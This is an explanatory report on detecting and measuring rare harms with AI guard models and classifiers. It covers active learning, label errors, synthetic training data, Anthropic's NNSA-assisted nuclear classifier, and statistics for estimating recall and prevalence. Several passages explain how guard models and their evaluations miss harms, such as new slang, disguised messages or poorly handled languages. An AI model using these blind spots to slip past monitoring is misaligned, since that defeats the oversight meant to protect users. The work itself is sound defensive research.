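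The blind spot also depends on the task. In a second test, Silcock and Löwe made world news and sports articles rare in a news collection and gave the classifiers only world news examples to start with. Every active learning method then found at least 86% of the sports articles, and uncertainty sampling produced the best F1. Sports articles are easy to recognise after a few examples. Hate speech is harder to recognise, and no method reached 20% precision on it, even when its prevalence was above 1% rather than the 1 in 10,000 used earlier.

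More elaborate classifiers have trouble with rare harms too. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes an entry that combined nine models for each part of a competition on harmful German posts. The entry won all four parts, but its macro F1 on violence was only 54.8%.

OpenAI's 2022 system had no stream for finding unfamiliar texts. Markov and colleagues say the computation required kept them from exploring methods for finding varied texts. They also measured performance by category, so their results wouldn't show whether the system kept missing one kind of self-harm.

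A search can also start from the known examples instead of the classifier's scores. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for Google ads that become offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. They linked ads with similar images and landing pages into a network. Starting from ads that people had labeled offensive, an algorithm spread the label along the links, and the ads it reached supplied borderline cases for training. This method can find an offensive ad with completely different wording, but the ad must still resemble a known one in some way.

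People labeled several thousand of these cases to train a large model, which then labeled millions more to train a small, fast one. In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairings by more than 80% compared with Google's earlier classifier, at the same false positive rate. But the earlier classifier had a simpler design and had learned only from human labels, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the search.

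### Getting the labels right

Label errors do more damage when positives are scarce. Suppose 2,000 texts include 13 examples of violent hate, and labelers wrongly mark just 0.5% of the others as violent hate. That adds about ten false examples, so more than 40% of the "positives" in the training set are wrong. Repeating the positives during training, a common remedy for imbalance, also repeats the errors. Kumar and colleagues found that this repetition brought only marginal benefits and often amplified the noise in their labels.

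In small audits of each category, Markov and colleagues had auditors recheck ten texts that labelers had marked as harmful, to catch false positives, and ten that the model scored above 0.5, to catch harm that labelers had missed. Twenty texts give only a rough estimate, and the check for missed harm, like the search, overlooks harmful texts that the model scores low.

They also looked for errors by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half, and using each model to score the other half. If a model's prediction differed from the label, they added the text to a list of suspected errors. Auditors checked a random portion of the list, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabeled the whole list. In a very rare category, this method probably also flags correctly labeled but unusual examples, because the other half may contain nothing like them.

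Expert labels can reduce the number of examples a classifier needs. In Krause and Chang (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a language model sorts Google ads into categories such as clickbait and harmless. Experts then label pairs of very similar ads that the model put in different categories. Krause and Chang trained one model on about 250 to 450 expert labels and another on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each model agreed with the experts, whose agreement with each other was about 0.8.

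| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a lot, and the smaller one matched its old score with a tiny fraction of the data. But the comparison changed both the choice of ads and the quality of the labels. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so better labels alone could explain much of the gain. Krause and Chang say that their approach reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above 0.8. The search can also miss a new type of harmful ad. If the language model labels every ad of that type harmless, none will form a mismatched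 pair with a similar ad, and the experts may never see one.

### Writing examples by machine

A language model can write examples of a harm that developers have barely seen in traffic. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-3 for this because they had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm and graphic violence. They filled a prompt template with random details, which made the texts more varied. One prompt was for an online forum post about someone who cuts themselves, narrated by a friend who is a young teenage girl, with some writing errors and the word "camera", but without the phrase "self-harm".

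For categories that remained scarce after several rounds of active learning, Markov and colleagues gave a language model real examples and asked it for more. People then labeled the new texts and inspected them for bias. The researchers report a noticeable improvement from this, but their main published comparison, which gives AUPRC on real traffic, is less encouraging.

| Training data | Self-harm | Graphic violence | Hate |
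|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.165 | 0.417 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.551 |
| All of these plus 60,000 labeled examples from traffic | 0.621 | 0.443 | 0.843 |

Synthetic data barely improved detection of self-harm and worsened detection of graphic violence, while real traffic greatly improved both. However, OpenAI seems to have designed much of the synthetic data to stop its classifier from reacting to the mere mention of certain groups. The team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket", to teach the classifier that neither the group nor the insult is hateful alone. The team credits the 69,000 synthetic examples with the improvement in detecting hate. Templates like these would teach a classifier little about self-harm, so the table is only weak evidence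 against synthetic data written specifically for self-harm.

The drop for graphic violence could also be partly chance. The test set had about 5,500 texts from traffic. If OpenAI drew them at random, they included only about 14 cases of graphic violence and five of self-harm.

Another experiment suggests that the synthetic texts made the classifier worse because it had seen no real traffic. Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabeled texts from OpenAI's traffic and trained the classifier so that a second network could not easily tell, from the classifier's internal representation, whether a text came from a public dataset or from traffic. This pushes the classifier towards features that both sources share. With only public labels, AUPRC rose from 0.063 to 0.281 on self-harm and from 0.165 to 0.453 on graphic violence. Adding the synthetic examples then raised AUPRC on graphic violence to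 0.507. The method is therefore useful to a developer with plenty of traffic but hardly any labels. Its gain on self-harm nearly disappeared once the 60,000 labeled texts were available.

Adding synthetic data in bulk made Markov and colleagues' classifier worse. They used GPT-3 to generate twice as many examples as their labeled training set contained, and took each label from the prompt. If the prompt requested a text about self-harm, they labeled the result self-harm even if GPT-3 had written something harmless. They suspect that these errors harmed the performance of a classifier that already had plenty of good data. Many earlier studies that found a benefit had started with only a handful of labels, so the same noisy data may help a developer who has ten examples, even if it hurts one with tens of thousands.

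By 2026, synthetic data could do much better. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates the guard model it sells to businesses. For a new harm category, staff provide a description and at least 30 examples. Three large language models then write about 4,000 conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless, all on the same topic. If the topic is gambling, a harmful conversation helps someone gamble, while a harmless one might discourage it. If the harmless conversations were ordinary traffic instead, the guard model could succeed in training by flagging every mention of gambling.

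The system checks each label against the rules for that category and sends faulty conversations back for rewriting. The current guard model then classifies every conversation eight times. The training set includes every conversation that the model gets wrong at least once or for which its result is uncertain, along with a smaller number of easy ones. Sangfor tested the results mainly on real customer traffic.

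| New harm category | Qwen3Guard-8B, F1 | Sangfor before the update, F1 | Sangfor after the update, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.2% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 55.4% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 63.2% | 60.0% | 98.6% |

The low scores in the first row partly reflect a gap in the taxonomy, since a guard model can't be expected to flag territorial claims unless someone has defined them as harmful. Training on the conversations mattered more than selecting among them. For gambling, training on all 4,000 conversations gave an F1 of 97.3%, compared with 98.6% for the selected 2,740. Training on only the 2,080 difficult ones gave 90.1%, so the easy ones are worth keeping.

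These results are impressive for 30 examples and about two hours of staff time per category, but there are some reasons to discount them. Sangfor releases an update only when F1 on the new category reaches 95%, and it appears to measure this on the published test sets, so the last column could not have included a low score. The false positive rate for gambling was 1.5%. That may be fine for a bank whose customers often ask about gambling, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. The method also depends on what language models can write. The system failed on one of 15 new threats over two months, an attack in a language that the models handled poorly.

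### Nuclear weapons, where real examples hardly exist

For some harms, developers cannot collect even 30 real examples. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon, and much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is secret. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been testing Anthropic's model Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge since April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

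After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. They built a classifier from this expert definition instead of a large collection of real cases.

The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts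 and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

The absence of false positives is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because the test probably included few harmless prompts. If missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts produced an overall error of 3.8%, then about 73% of the prompts were harmful, and a set of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. With no false positives among 80 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a harm this rare, even a rate of 0.1% would mean that nearly all flags were false.

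Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it produced false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concludes that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic data doesn't capture well.

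The classifier also caught dangerous-looking prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But the testers were using deliberately worrying prompts, and someone who wanted a weapon might ask more careful questions. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no precision or recall figures for it. Precision would be fairly easy to estimate by reviewing the flags, but recall is much harder because it depends on how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

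## How can recall be measured when there are hardly any positives?

Recall depends only on the harmful messages in a test set. Adding thousands of harmless ones improves the estimate of the false alarm rate but leaves recall as uncertain as before. For a rare harm, a developer may have only ten positives, and even if a guard model catches all ten, its true recall could still be well below 100%.

### What a perfect score proves

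A guard model with a true recall of 74% would still catch ten positives in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score on ten positives therefore gives a lower limit on recall of only about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after n positives without a miss, the lower limit is the value r at which rⁿ = 0.05.

The last column below shows how many random messages people would have to label, on average, to find that many positives. It assumes a prevalence of 0.03%, about the share of violent hate in Markov and colleagues' random sample.

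| Positives, all caught | Recall could be as low as | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 33,000 |
| 30 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 59 | 95% | 197,000 |
| 299 | 99% | 997,000 |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same limits. If a guard model misses a share m of positives, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. After 59 catches in a row, the miss rate could be as high as 3/59, or about 5%. The rule is a little rough for very small tests. For ten catches it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

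These limits assume that the classifier catches every positive. A single miss raises the number of positives needed to claim a recall above 95% from 59 to 93.

It is easy to put the wrong sample size into the formula. *MemoReason* (2026) checked an automatic judge of answers against 200 human labels and found no disagreement. Using a slightly stricter two-sided limit, it reports a lower limit of 98.2% for recognising correct answers and the same for recognising wrong ones. But each answer was either correct or wrong, so the two figures can't both rest on 200 trials. If 20 of the 200 answers were wrong, the lower limit for recognising wrong answers would be about 83%.

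Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general formula for a classifier that misses some positives. Estimating a recall R with a standard error of w at prevalence ε takes about R(1 − R)/(w²ε) random labels. For a recall of 80% and a standard error of five percentage points, the sample must contain 64 positives, which takes about 213,000 labels at a prevalence of 0.03%. Estimating an accuracy of 80% with the same standard error takes only 64 labels, because every label counts towards accuracy.

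### How averages hide a rare category

Many test reports give one score for all harms, which avoids the shortage of positives but hides how the model performs on rare categories. Suppose a guard model catches 900 of 1,000 insults and 2 of 10 threats. A micro average pools the examples and gives a recall of 902 out of 1,010, or 89%. A macro average takes the mean of the two recalls, 90% and 20%, and gives 55%. The macro average reflects the low recall on threats, but half of its weight depends on ten examples. With 2 of 10 caught, the true recall on threats could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

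*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) has a real example from political science. Two classifiers had similar F1 scores over all classes, 0.83 and 0.80, but scored 0.62 and 0.30 on the rarest classes.

On the *Poly-Guard* test items based on Instagram's rules, 19 guard models had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 in Llama Guard 4. That drop is small and may be due to chance, but the average would also have hidden a larger one.

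The share of harmful items in a test set also affects F1. The table below shows this for a hypothetical guard model with a constant 80% recall and 5% false positive rate.

| Test set | Share harmful | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 44% | 0.86 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.65 |
| Traffic with a rare harm | 0.03% | 0.01 |

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, tests guard models on XSTest, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and some of the models tested are NVIDIA's. The headline score is the plain average of F1 on the three datasets, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. This keeps the largest dataset from dominating, but the average does not clearly indicate how a model would perform on any real stream of traffic.

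The comparison also scores only "safe" against "unsafe", without harm categories. ToxicChat has roughly 350 toxic prompts. If five of them concerned self-harm, a guard model that missed all five would lose 1.4 points of recall on that dataset and less than half a point in the three-dataset average. Artificial Analysis advises operators in high-stakes fields to give more weight to recall on their own harms than to overall F1.

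*Poly-Guard* is further still from real prevalence, because it pairs each harmful item with a harmless one on the same topic. On social media items, average precision was 0.70 and average recall was 0.48, and *Poly-Guard* concludes that guard models lean towards avoiding false positives. With half the items harmful, those averages imply a false positive rate of around 20%. If 1 in 10,000 items were harmful, the same rates would mean that only about one flag in 4,300 was correct. Real traffic would cause fewer false alarms, because the test's harmless items are deliberately difficult, but the guard models look cautious about flagging only because half of the test is harmful.

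Accuracy and ROC AUC can both stay high however rare the harm is, so they would not reveal any of this. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which tests guard models on unbalanced data, therefore gives more weight to AUPRC and to F1 on the harmful class.

AUPRC needs a test set with realistic prevalence, or one reweighted to match. It is also unstable when positives are few. If a test set has five positives and a guard model ranks them above everything else, its AUPRC is 1, but if one of the five ranks 1,000th instead, AUPRC drops to 0.80. *Poly-Guard* leaves out AUPRC because several commercial guard models return no scores, which is a good reason. Its other reason, that the scores may not be reliable probabilities, matters less because AUPRC depends only on how the items rank.

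Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to precision and F1 because both shift with the share of positives. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items correctly passed. This suits their purpose of choosing an automatic judge to compare how often different AI models misbehave, but it can mislead someone choosing a filter for a rare harm. A guard model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, while one with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has 90%. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, about 0.2% of the first model's flags are correct, compared with 7% of the second's.

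A developer is better off reporting recall for each rare category, with its confidence limit and the number of positives used to calculate it. The difficulty is finding enough positives.

### Labeling the messages that matter most

Instead of labeling at random, people can label more of the messages that are likely to be harmful and then correct for the unequal selection. This is importance sampling. Each labeled message x gets a weight:

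w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the chance of selecting the message at random and q(x) is the chance of selecting it under the actual sampling plan. Estimated recall is the total weight of the harmful messages that the guard model flagged, divided by the total weight of all the harmful messages found. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so each labeled message's weight can be the number of messages it represents.

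Suppose a million messages include 300 harmful ones, and the guard model flags 240 of these, so its recall is 80%. The developer doesn't know these figures and can pay to have 3,300 messages labeled. The developer uses the guard model's scores to divide the messages into three groups.

| Group | Messages | Truly harmful | Labeled | Harmful found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 240 | 500 | 120 | 2 |
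| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 45 | 1,800 | 9 | 5 |
| Low scores | 990,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |

Random sampling would have found about one harmful message. This plan found 129, of which the guard model had flagged 120. That gives a recall of 93%, which is too high because the plan selected flagged messages more often than unflagged ones. With the weights, the estimate is (120 × 2) / (120 × 2 + 9 × 5), or 84%. The remaining error comes from the low scores, where the developer found no harmful messages.

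Importance sampling is already used successfully on harmful content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, and its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. However, relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

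### Letting each batch of labels guide the next

The best sampling plan depends on how likely each message is to be harmful and on the guard model's true performance, which the developer is trying to measure. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) address this by estimating both in rounds. Their algorithm, ACIS, was built for image classifiers and usually targets F1.

1. It calibrates the classifier's scores, since a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being a positive. Using the labels collected so far, it fits a curve from scores to probabilities that can only rise or stay level. In the first round it has no labels and uses the classifier's own verdicts instead.
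2. It computes the sampling plan that would give the most precise estimate if the calibrated probabilities and the current estimate of F1 were right. The first guess for F1 is 0.5.
3. People label a batch chosen by this plan, starting with 10 images and doubling the batch each round.
4. It estimates F1 from the weighted labels and returns to the first step. At the end it averages the estimates from several rounds, giving more influence to rounds with more total weight.

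The formula in the second step is simplest for recall. If c is an item's calibrated probability of being a positive and R is the estimated recall, the item's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − R)√c if the classifier flagged it and to R√c if not. Because of the square root, an unflagged item that is 100 times less likely to be a positive than another unflagged item still has a tenth of that item's chance of selection.

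Poms and colleagues tested ACIS on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, treating each category as a rare class. Its estimates were as precise as those of competing methods, with as little as a tenth of the labels. With 100 labels, the F1 estimate had a standard error of about 0.07. Even a conventional test on 50,000 random photographs had a standard error of 0.055, because it contained only about 50 positives per category.

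Labels chosen for one classifier also worked fairly well for two others, with at most twice the mean squared error. A company could therefore reuse one set of labels to compare similar guard models.

Marchant and Rubinstein use the same basic loop to estimate a wider range of measures, including precision-recall curves. They group the items by classifier score and arrange the groups in a tree, so that a label in one group also informs the estimates for neighbouring groups. On six of seven datasets, their method had the lowest error or tied for it. One task was to match product listings from two shops, where only about 1 in 1,075 pairs was a true match. With 5,000 labels, their estimated precision-recall curves stayed close to the true curve, while those from random sampling varied too much to be useful. On a balanced set of tweets, random sampling did about as well as their method.

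Poms and colleagues mostly used fewer than 300 labels, while Marchant and Rubinstein compared methods at 2,000, so the results don't show which approach is better. The more important difference is which items each method can select for labeling. Marchant and Rubinstein's method can select any relevant item, which guarantees that its estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate. Poms and colleagues' method, ACIS, needs fewer labels because it ignores most items with low scores.

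### Harms the search never reaches

For rare categories, ACIS samples only from the highest-scoring items. If a classifier flags 1,000 items, the first round draws from the top 6,000. By the fifth round, after 310 labels, it draws from the top 18,000. In the example above, the remaining 982,000 messages could not be selected. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample missed positives, but they found that the gain in precision far outweighed the bias.

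In the example, the formula for recall, given the true probabilities, would assign about 84% of the labels to the low-scoring group. With 3,300 labels, the standard error would still be roughly 21 percentage points, compared with 40 for random sampling. Ignoring that group reduces the standard error to about 4 points but makes recall look 4 points too high, which is a good trade.

But the trade is good only because the low-scoring group contains just 15 harmful messages. Suppose the guard model doesn't recognize new slang for threats and the group contains 150. True recall is then 55%, but a search limited to high scores still gives an estimate of 84%, with the same narrow confidence interval. The developer couldn't detect the error from the labels. If active learning also missed the slang, the guard model could fail to learn it and still pass the test, because the test would leave out those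 messages.

ImageNet is probably a mild test of this problem, because a classifier that misses a photograph of a baby stroller often still gives it a fairly high score, and because the results are averages over 1,000 categories. People who write harmful messages may deliberately disguise them, which should lead to much lower scores. Even on ImageNet, a simpler method that labels only the top-scoring images consistently overestimated F1 when there were few labels.

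Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, get some protection against overconfident classifiers by averaging each score with 0.5, usually with 90% of the weight on the score. The sampling plan then treats a score of zero as a 5% chance of being a positive. This helped when they tested it on images of handwritten digits, where no class is very rare. At a prevalence of 0.03%, however, a 5% chance is over 160 times too high for a typical message. About 99% of the labels would go to the low-scoring group, which is little better than random sampling. Giving 0.5 a much smaller weight would avoid this, but choosing that weight requires some idea of how many harmful messages get low scores.

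### Random checks, second detectors and planted cases

The most direct remedy is to label some randomly chosen messages with low scores. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing random draws into the sampling plan so that developers can reuse the labels for other measures. This also gives every message a chance of being selected.

A random check can reveal with little effort that detectors are missing many cases. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes a check for abusive behavior towards chatbots that its detectors had missed. Four of the 29 conversations contained mistreatment (13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). The detectors clearly missed some cases, though the true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval because the conversations came in clusters.

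Ruling out a blind spot takes far more labels. In the example, if 1,000 low-scoring messages are labeled and none is positive, the rule of three still allows about 0.3% of that group to be harmful. That is nearly 3,000 messages, which could bring recall down to 7%. To show that the group contains no more than 60 harmful messages, and that recall is therefore at least 70%, the developer would need about 49,500 labels with no positives among them. Finding a positive by chance doesn't help much either. There is a 1.5% chance that one of the 1,000 labels is positive, and because it would represent 990 messages, the recall estimate would fall from 84% to 19%.

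The same arithmetic applies to other tests with a large unflagged group. *Inside-Out* (2025) used a language model to judge answers to factual questions. For one kind of question, the judge rejected 311,324 answers, and the paper estimated that 3,426 of those it accepted were correct. The paper's human checks suggest that the judge missed very few correct answers, but if 1% of the rejected answers were correct, its recall would be about 52%.

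A second detector can find misses with less effort if it works differently from the guard model. Suppose moderators confirm 50 threats from user reports, and the guard model had flagged 30 of them. Its estimated recall is 60%, even though the total number of threats is unknown. This estimate assumes that users are no more likely to report threats the guard model catches than ones it misses. Two guard models trained on similar data would badly violate the equivalent assumption. If each catches 80% of ordinary threats and none in a new slang, comparing them gives an estimated recall of 80%. If the slang makes up 40% of all threats, the true recall is 48%.

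Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine several classifiers' scores with a few labels. Their method, SSME, assumes that positives and negatives have different patterns of scores. It estimates both patterns from the labeled and unlabeled examples together, then estimates how likely each unlabeled example is to be positive. In tests with 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabeled examples, on tasks that included toxic comments, it reduced the error in measures such as AUPRC to about a fifth of the error from labels alone. At a prevalence of 0.03%, a sample of 1,000 examples would include a positive less than a third of the time. SSME would also tend to count a harm as harmless if every classifier gave it a low score.

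Developers can also plant known harmful messages in the traffic and count how many the guard model flags. This supplies positives however rare the harm is, and 59 catches in a row would show a recall above 95% for messages like those planted. The test doesn't measure recall for forms of the harm that nobody thought to plant. Fifty-nine rewordings of one threat are also much weaker evidence than 59 separate threats, because the guard model is likely to catch all of the rewordings or none.

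Planted cases can also keep human labelers alert. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, note that people miss more positives when positives are rare. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, they kept the share of abnormal blood cells among the unlabeled images at 20% but varied the share among the practice images that came with feedback. Labelers missed fewer abnormal cells when the practice images were balanced. Rare harms make up far less than 20% of messages, so labelers may miss a larger share of them in a random check of low-scoring messages, where they might see thousands of harmless ones in a row. Each positive they miss there makes the guard model's recall look higher than it is.

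### Correcting a language-model judge

Language models can label far more messages than people can, but they make mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked on correcting for these mistakes with a small human-labeled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods. In the simplest version of one method, prediction-powered inference, a model labels a large set of messages and people label a small random sample of the same kind. Researchers then take the model's result on the large set and subtract the average difference between the model's labels and the human ones on the small sample. A refined version gives the model's labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

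To measure recall, a developer could apply this to the messages that the guard model did not flag and estimate how many harmful ones it missed. According to the variance formula in Chen and colleagues, when the harm is rare, the refined version would save a share of human labels roughly equal to the judge's recall multiplied by its precision. The table below assumes a judge with 90% recall that labels far more messages than people do.

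| Share of messages that are harmful | Saved if judge's false positive rate is 1% | Saved if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 89% |
| 1% | 42% | 89% |
| 0.03% | 2% | 66% |

A judge that is very useful for a common harm can therefore be almost useless for a rare one. Published tests mostly cover the common case. Chen and colleagues simulate prevalences from 10% to 90%, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a safety benchmark in which about 52.5% of the conversations are risky.

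In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to improve failure rate estimates when the human sample is very small. They use the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's recall and false positive rate, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they grouped items by the judge's confidence. With few positives, the range for the judge's recall is too wide to add much information. If the human sample contains three positives and the judge catches all three, the range runs from about 59% to 97%.

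Small samples can also make confidence intervals too narrow. In simulations from *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), one correction method's intervals contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time when it used 20 human labels. The outcomes in those simulations were not especially rare, and 20 labels for a rare harm would usually include no positives.

A judge may be more useful for finding missed harms than for correcting an estimate. In the earlier example, a judge with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% could be run on all 990,000 low-scoring messages. It would flag about 13 or 14 of the 15 harmful ones, along with about 99 harmless ones, and people could check all of these in a day. A large company could afford the computing, since the Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe labels over a million items a day with language models. With a false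 positive rate of 1%, people would have to check about 9,900 false alarms instead. If the judge misses the same slang as the guard model, the harmful messages will remain undetected, and the developer will have to go back to labeling at random.

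## How can one count a harm that almost never happens?

The easiest figure for a company to publish is the share of messages its guard model flags. That share differs from the harm's actual prevalence because the model misses some harmful messages and, when a harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms.

### Correcting the flagged share

A guard model flags a share of the harmful messages equal to its recall, and a share of the harmless ones equal to its false positive rate:

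flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the prevalence gives flagged share − false positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false positive rate), so:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys that rely on an imperfect medical test.

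Suppose a guard model flags 0.17% of messages, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.10%. The prevalence is (0.17% − 0.10%) / (80% − 0.10%), or 0.088%, about half the flagged share. The table shows how the prevalence changes with other error rates.

| False positive rate | Prevalence at 60% recall | At 80% recall | At 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.088% | 0.074% |
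| 0.15% | 0.033% | 0.025% | 0.021% |

Changing the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate sixfold, while changing recall by 35 points changes it by a factor of only 1.6. The estimate is zero at a false positive rate of 0.17% and negative above that. A negative estimate is a sign that one of the assumed rates is wrong.

Measuring a false positive rate this precisely takes a great many labels. If people label 10,000 harmless messages and the guard model flagged ten of them, the rate is 0.10%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The upper end exceeds the flagged share, so false positives could account for every flag, and the 10,000 labels can't rule out that the harm never occurs.

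Reviewing only the flagged messages takes much less work. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives the share of messages that are both flagged and harmful, and dividing that by recall gives the prevalence. In the example, precision is 41%. Reviewing 400 flags would measure it to within about five points, which puts the prevalence between 0.077% and 0.098% if recall is 80%. But recall is still uncertain, and if the guard model misses some new slang and its true recall is 55%, the prevalence is 0.13%.

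Companies also have to measure error rates on current traffic. When events in the Middle East set off false alarms in Anthropic's nuclear classifier, the share of traffic it flagged would have gone up even if nobody had asked about building a weapon.

### OpenAI's figures

In its October 27, 2025 post announcing its emotional reliance tests, OpenAI also estimated the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

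| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups of users also overlap. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* added them up to nearly three million people, but the total could be as low as 1.2 million.

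OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that, with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It also said its system has to tolerate some false positives to reach useful recall. But it didn't publish the system's precision, recall or false positive rate, and it gave no confidence intervals or sample size for the estimates. It also didn't say whether 0.07% is the raw flagged share or a corrected estimate.

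That last omission could change the estimate sevenfold. Suppose 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged and recall is 80%. With no false positives, about 700,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system wrongly flags 0.06% of other users, the estimate falls to about 100,000.

### Tests that avoid the shortage

Real cases are too rare to show reliably how well ChatGPT responds to them, so OpenAI also tested it on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. The table gives the October model's results and two other measures of improvement.

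| Area | Undesired responses in real traffic | Pass rate on difficult tests, August and October models | Undesired responses according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | down 65% | 27% and 92% | down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | down 65% | 77% and 91% | down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | down about 80% | 50% and 97% | down 42% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o instead of the August model, so their results don't contradict the rest of the table. The jumps in test scores probably exaggerate the improvement because of how OpenAI chose the cases.

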